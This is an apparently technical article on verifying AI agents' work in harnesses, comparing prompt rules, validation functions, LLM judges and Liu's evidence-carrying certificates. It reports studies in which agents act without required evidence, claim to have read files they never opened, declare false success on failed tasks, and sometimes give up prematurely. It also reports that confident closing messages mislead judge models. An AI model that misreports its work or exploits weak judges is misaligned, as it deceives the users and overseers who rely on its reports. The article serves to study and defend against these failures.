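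Agents may also act without information they need. Lin and colleagues removed one decisive record from each of 43 cases that called for a single action. Three combinations of model and harness still took the action in a total of 66 runs, or 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs each combination completed. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the missing record, although this doesn't show that it noticed the record was missing before it acted.

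Even with all the records in place, agents across ten combinations of model and harness made 37.0% to 66.9% of their attempts at a single action before gathering the required evidence. When they gathered it first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time. A harness that delays the action until the evidence is complete would target the step that most often goes wrong.

### Rules, required calls and validation functions

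Suppose the agent answers that the station's architect was Jonas Tveld, who designed the town's railway museum. The table lists five checks, ordered by how much passing each one is meant to establish.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Outcome for "Jonas Tveld" |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | Nothing, because the harness checks nothing | Accepted |
| Required earlier tool call | Some tool ran before the answer | Accepted |
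| Validation function that searches the results | The name appears in an observation | Accepted |
| Second model as judge | Another model found the answer convincing | Probably refused |
| Check of each claim against the record | The cited result concerns the station and gives this name | Refused |

The easiest option is a rule in the prompt. In the tests with a missing record, Lin and colleagues tried a system warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe. The three agents still acted in 21, 20 and 21 of the 43 cases, compared with 23, 20 and 23 without the warning.

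General instructions to check the work help a little. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to verify their work, using seven models. An instruction in the system prompt raised average accuracy by 3.3 points on terminal tasks and 3.9 on bug fixing. The same instruction in the user's message raised it by 1.2 points on terminal tasks and lowered it by 1.1 on bug fixing.

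A harness can also refuse any answer that comes before a successful tool call. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports 469 wrong runs by proprietary models in which no tool ran. Nearly all of these (462) went wrong because one reply combined a tool call with an answer, and the harness accepted the answer without running the tool. Requiring one successful call would have blocked the answers in all 469 runs.

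But the requirement is easy to satisfy because the call doesn't have to return anything useful. Even a stricter version that required a call to the right tool could have let through up to 65 of the 66 unsupported actions in Lin and colleagues' tests.

A validation function can examine what the tools returned. Hugging Face's smolagents runs the functions that a developer lists under `final_answer_checks` before it accepts an answer. A minimal check could look like this:

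```
def appears_in_results(final_answer, memory, agent):
    return any(str(final_answer) in (getattr(step, "observations", None) or "")
               for step in memory.steps)
```

This function refuses a name that appears in no observation. It accepts Jonas Tveld, and it refuses a correct answer that the agent had to calculate or reword. It also returns only true or false, so a developer who wants the model to repair its answer has to report the specific fault separately.

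A stricter function can compare the answer with the agent's calls and, for example, refuse a report that an email was sent if no email tool succeeded. It can also check the agent's claims about which files it read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents' reports with a record of which file contents reached them. A run counts as overclaimed if the agent says it read files in full but never touched at least one of them and doesn't disclose the gap. If the agent lists the files it says it read in a separate field, ordinary code can make most of this comparison.

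### A second model as judge

A judge model can interpret text, so it may detect that a sentence about the museum doesn't answer a question about the station. But judges that only read the record of a run can be unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested them on false success, in which an agent reports that it completed a task but the database shows that it didn't. Of 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight model families, 616 (35.6%) ended in false success.

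Advani tested how well five judge models could tell false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best result across five prompts was 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't improve it.

Confident language misled the judges. Three of them rated failed runs that ended with a claim of success as more complete than failed runs that ended with an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best score came from a prompt that left out the agent's closing message.

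Simple classifiers trained on the wording of labelled runs scored about 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. If people could review only 10% of runs, one of these classifiers would find 72% of the false successes, while the best LLM judge would find 13%. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, so it is better for choosing runs to review than for refusing answers automatically. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

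Judges can also miss details. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that accepted a screen because it resembled the target, overlooked an unfinished part of the task, or missed a condition such as "nearest" or a specific date. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tries to prevent such errors with a judge that must cite at least one piece of verified evidence before giving credit and may not rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

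Letting the judge gather its own evidence seems to help. In one group of designs, Zhang and colleagues gave the judge, a separate and cheaper model, access to the agent's workspace. It could run tests but not change the work, and it sent its findings back to the agent. In another group, the harness simply rejected the agent's attempt to finish and told it to continue.

| Design | Gain on terminal tasks (points) | Gain on bug fixing (points) | Cost, relative to no check |
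|---|---|---|---|
| Reject and continue | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

In one run, an agent wrote a pattern to find dates in a log, tested it and declared it finished. The critic then tried a line with the date before the IP address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent used that failing example to correct the pattern. These gains are in final accuracy, so they don't show how often the critic approved bad work or objected to good work.

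Refusing an answer without giving a specific reason also helped little in *PlanBench-XL*. Liu and colleagues had the harness prompt the agent to keep exploring whenever it submitted a wrong answer, up to five times per run. Most models gained less than five points, even though the harness had access to the correct answers and refused only wrong ones.

### Checking each claim against the record

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, takes the decision away from models altogether. With Evidence-Carrying Termination, a run can end as complete only if the model submits a certificate that ordinary code can verify. The method uses three documents:

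- The contract lists the values the answer must contain, the entities and dates they must concern, the calculations the agent may use, and the numerical error allowed. The developer supplies it before the run, and the agent can't change it.
- The ledger holds receipts for tool results. Each receipt identifies the call and the value it returned, and records whether the call succeeded, whether the result passed validation, and which entity and date it concerns.
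- The certificate is the model's proposed answer. Each claim has the form (slot, value, evidence IDs, transform), where a slot is one of the required values and a transform is the calculation that produces it.

The verifier then works through the certificate:

1. It compares digests, which are short fingerprints computed from the contents, to confirm that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger.
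2. It confirms that the certificate fills every required slot and adds no forbidden ones.
3. It looks up each cited receipt and confirms that the call succeeded and the result passed validation.
4. It compares the number of receipts, their entities and their dates with the contract.
5. It confirms that the contract allows the calculation, repeats the calculation from the recorded values and compares the result with the claim.

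The fifth step, the replay, works because the certificate can name only calculations from a fixed list, such as sums, differences, ratios and sorting, and can't contain code. The verifier returns `complete` if every check passes. If any check fails or the verifier crashes, it returns `continue` with codes for the reasons.

As an invented example, suppose the question is how many more visitors the Halvorsted railway museum had in May 2026 than in April 2026.

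```
contract:    slot "increase"; museum = Halvorsted;
             months = 2026-05 and 2026-04; transform = difference
ledger:      r1  visitors(Halvorsted, 2026-05) = 1420   succeeded, validated
             r2  visitors(Halvorsted, 2026-04) = 1180   succeeded, validated
certificate: ("increase", 240, [r1, r2], difference)
```

This certificate passes. Suppose the agent had queried May 2025 by mistake, and the tool had returned 1,420 for that month too.

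| Check | Correct dates | r1 is for May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digests match | Pass | Pass |
| "increase" has a value | Pass | Pass |
| Both calls succeeded, with valid results | Pass | Pass |
| Museum and months match the contract | Pass | Fail |
| 1,420 − 1,180 = 240 | Pass | Not reached, but would pass |

The number is right in both cases, but only the correct dates support it. The model can't fix the second certificate by relabelling the month, because the date is in the receipt. It has to call the tool again for May 2026. The simple search function above would have refused both versions, because 240 doesn't appear in any observation.

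### What the certificate prevented and what it cost

Liu first tested the verifier on fixed records of 36 tasks, such as looking up a value, adding several together or comparing two periods. Each task had one sound record and eight with a deliberate fault, such as a missing slot, a changed date, an altered value or a citation of a nonexistent receipt. The verifier approved all 36 sound records and none of the 288 faulty ones. A model that judged the full record approved 56 faulty records and withheld approval from 18 sound ones.

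The main comparison was with a completion critic from existing agent software, which approved 252 faulty records. The critic was a weak baseline because it has permissive shortcuts for accepting an answer and used them on every record.

In tests that removed one check at a time, the verifier approved 36 altered answers without the replay. Without the scope check, it approved 12 records with a wrong entity or date. Removing the check for forged references changed nothing, because other checks caught the same faults.

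A second study let the agents continue working. Each run began either with all the evidence or with something missing that the agent could still obtain. The agent could then make up to four decisions and three more tool calls. The main analysis covers 22 new tasks with three runs from each starting point, so each policy had 66 sound starts and 66 incomplete ones. The controller in the table is the existing critic plus its surrounding software, which allows one attempt to recover.

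| What approves the ending | Premature unsupported endings, of 66 | Sound runs held back, of 66 | Supported completions, of 132 | Decision turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 | 0 | 84 | 1.02 |
| Controller | 40 | 0 | 92 | 1.09 |
| Model judging the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Certificate | 0 | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

The certificate prevented every premature unsupported ending without blocking any sound runs. The judge let fewer bad endings through than the controller, but it blocked nearly a third of the sound runs and had the fewest supported completions.

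The certificate added an average of 0.90 decision turns, 4,653 tokens, 2.34 seconds and about a quarter of a cent per run compared with the controller. The difference between 97 and 92 supported completions could be due to chance, so the stricter rule probably didn't reduce completions much, if at all.

Refusing a bad answer often didn't lead to a good one. The verifier held back no sound runs, so presumably 66 of its 97 completions came from runs that started out sound, and only 31 came from the 66 incomplete runs. In the other 35 incomplete runs, the user would have received no approved answer.

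The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the verifier approves an answer only if it passes the checks, and most of Liu's faults break exactly those checks. On three kinds of fault that weren't in the first study, the verifier had no premature endings in 18 runs, compared with 6 in 18 for the controller. That result is encouraging, but the sample is small and Liu had still designed those faults around the contract.

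The tests used only synthetic tasks, predictable tools and a single model setup. The guarantee also depends on the contract and the ledger being correct. If the contract doesn't require a date, an answer for the wrong year passes. If the software that writes the receipts consistently records a false value, the certificate still passes.

### Questions without a ready-made contract

Lin and colleagues used a similar method to score finished runs on more varied tasks, including customer service, healthcare and smart homes. They specified in advance what evidence each case required, and code compared it with the record. When people audited 300 of the code's judgments about whether evidence supported an action, they found 3 false approvals among 150 and 2 false refusals among 150. An earlier version had refused four valid runs because it handled dates incorrectly.

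Writing the requirements was harder than checking them. Two annotators with relevant expertise reviewed 120 cases and agreed 93.4% of the time on whether a requirement was necessary and 86.7% of the time on whether the record established it. A developer can justify writing requirements for a refund procedure that runs thousands of times, but nobody can list in advance the values required for an open question, such as why a town lost its railway.

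A model can write the contract instead. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses models to extract the claims in finished work and the obligations in the task, then runs checks and keeps the evidence. It judged 445 recorded terminal runs more accurately than the strongest model judge in the comparison. A user can inspect and repeat its checks, but an obligation the model misses goes unchecked, just as it would if a developer had left it out of the contract.

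Lin and colleagues also tried having the agent organize its own evidence before acting. The agent listed the relevant questions, marked each as supported, missing or violated, and cited the calls that answered it. The harness checked only the format and whether the cited calls existed. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Single action, before → after | Branching workflow, before → after | All interactive tasks, before → after |
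|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.3 → 66.4 | 65.9 → 39.4 | 62.6 → 53.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.7 → 74.0 | 64.4 → 32.6 | 60.7 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 58.8 → 78.6 | 53.8 → 65.2 | 62.1 → 73.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.1 → 27.5 | 34.1 → 26.5 | 28.6 → 25.8 |

Three of these models did better on single actions, but only Qwen improved overall. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's loss may come from technical trouble, because only 88.8% of its runs with this method finished.

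For open questions, a harness can still enforce part of the check by requiring each sentence of the answer to quote an observation and give its step number. Code can then confirm that the call succeeded and that the observation contains the quoted words. A judge can compare each sentence with its quotation without seeing the agent's confident summary. This would catch invented sources and many misreadings, but the judge could still be wrong about whether a quotation justifies an inference.

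### Reporting that no answer was found

A harness that refuses unsupported answers must also let the agent report failure. Otherwise, an agent whose tools are broken can only keep searching until it reaches the step limit or submit guesses until one passes the check. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

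In one test, a simple addition to the prompt required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave an unsupported value or a false excuse on 688 requests that its tool should have been able to answer.

| Prompt | Dishonest replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Base the answer on the tool's result | 14.10 |
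| The same, plus an instruction to verify the result | 6.54 |
| Instruction to verify in place of the original one | 4.51 |
| Original instruction, plus the status line | 0.87 |

The status line worked better than the instructions to verify, probably because it gave the model something it was allowed to write when it had no answer. It also helped when Sethi and colleagues added it to the prompts of three frameworks. With the smolagents prompt, for example, the rate fell from 12.06% to 5.81%. This effect was much larger than the one Lin and colleagues got from warning agents about missing evidence, so a prompt rule can work if it names an acceptable alternative.

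A harness can use a simple text search to find `FAILED` in the status line and refuse any answer marked with it. In the tests, more than 99% of the replies marked this way were honest reports. But every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the tests don't show how often the line would make a model report failure when the tool had worked. Nor do they show whether the line would stop a model from answering from memory, because the facts were fictional.

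Agents may not report failure even when they have a way to do so. In Advani's second set of runs, on simulated everyday apps, agents could end with a status of "success" or "fail". The ReAct agents wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. These runs used older models such as GPT-4o.

Agents can also give up too easily. GPT-5.4 gave up on solvable tasks in *PlanBench-XL*, and in cases where the right outcome was to take no action, Lin and colleagues' agents stopped before finishing the required investigation 21.7% to 62.9% of the time. A report of failure therefore needs a check too. *AgentAbstain* (2026) offers a useful standard, which requires the agent to name the missing capability, the failed tool or the conflict between sources. An agent doesn't meet this standard if it works around a failure and presents the result as complete, or if it silently chooses one of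 two conflicting sources.

A harness could ask for the report in a fixed form:

```
{"status": "not_found", "missing": "architect of the station",
 "reason": "tool_failure", "calls_tried": ["call_3", "call_5"]}
```

Code can confirm that the agent made these calls and that they failed. If the transcript shows an untried source, the harness can return the report and name that source.

Liu's contract can also treat missing data as a supported answer. If every cited receipt shows an empty value, the certificate can state that no value exists, and this claim passes the same checks as any other. A broken tool provides no evidence about whether the value exists, so Liu keeps a separate ending for that case, `stuck`, which requires its own rule about whether any way to recover remains.
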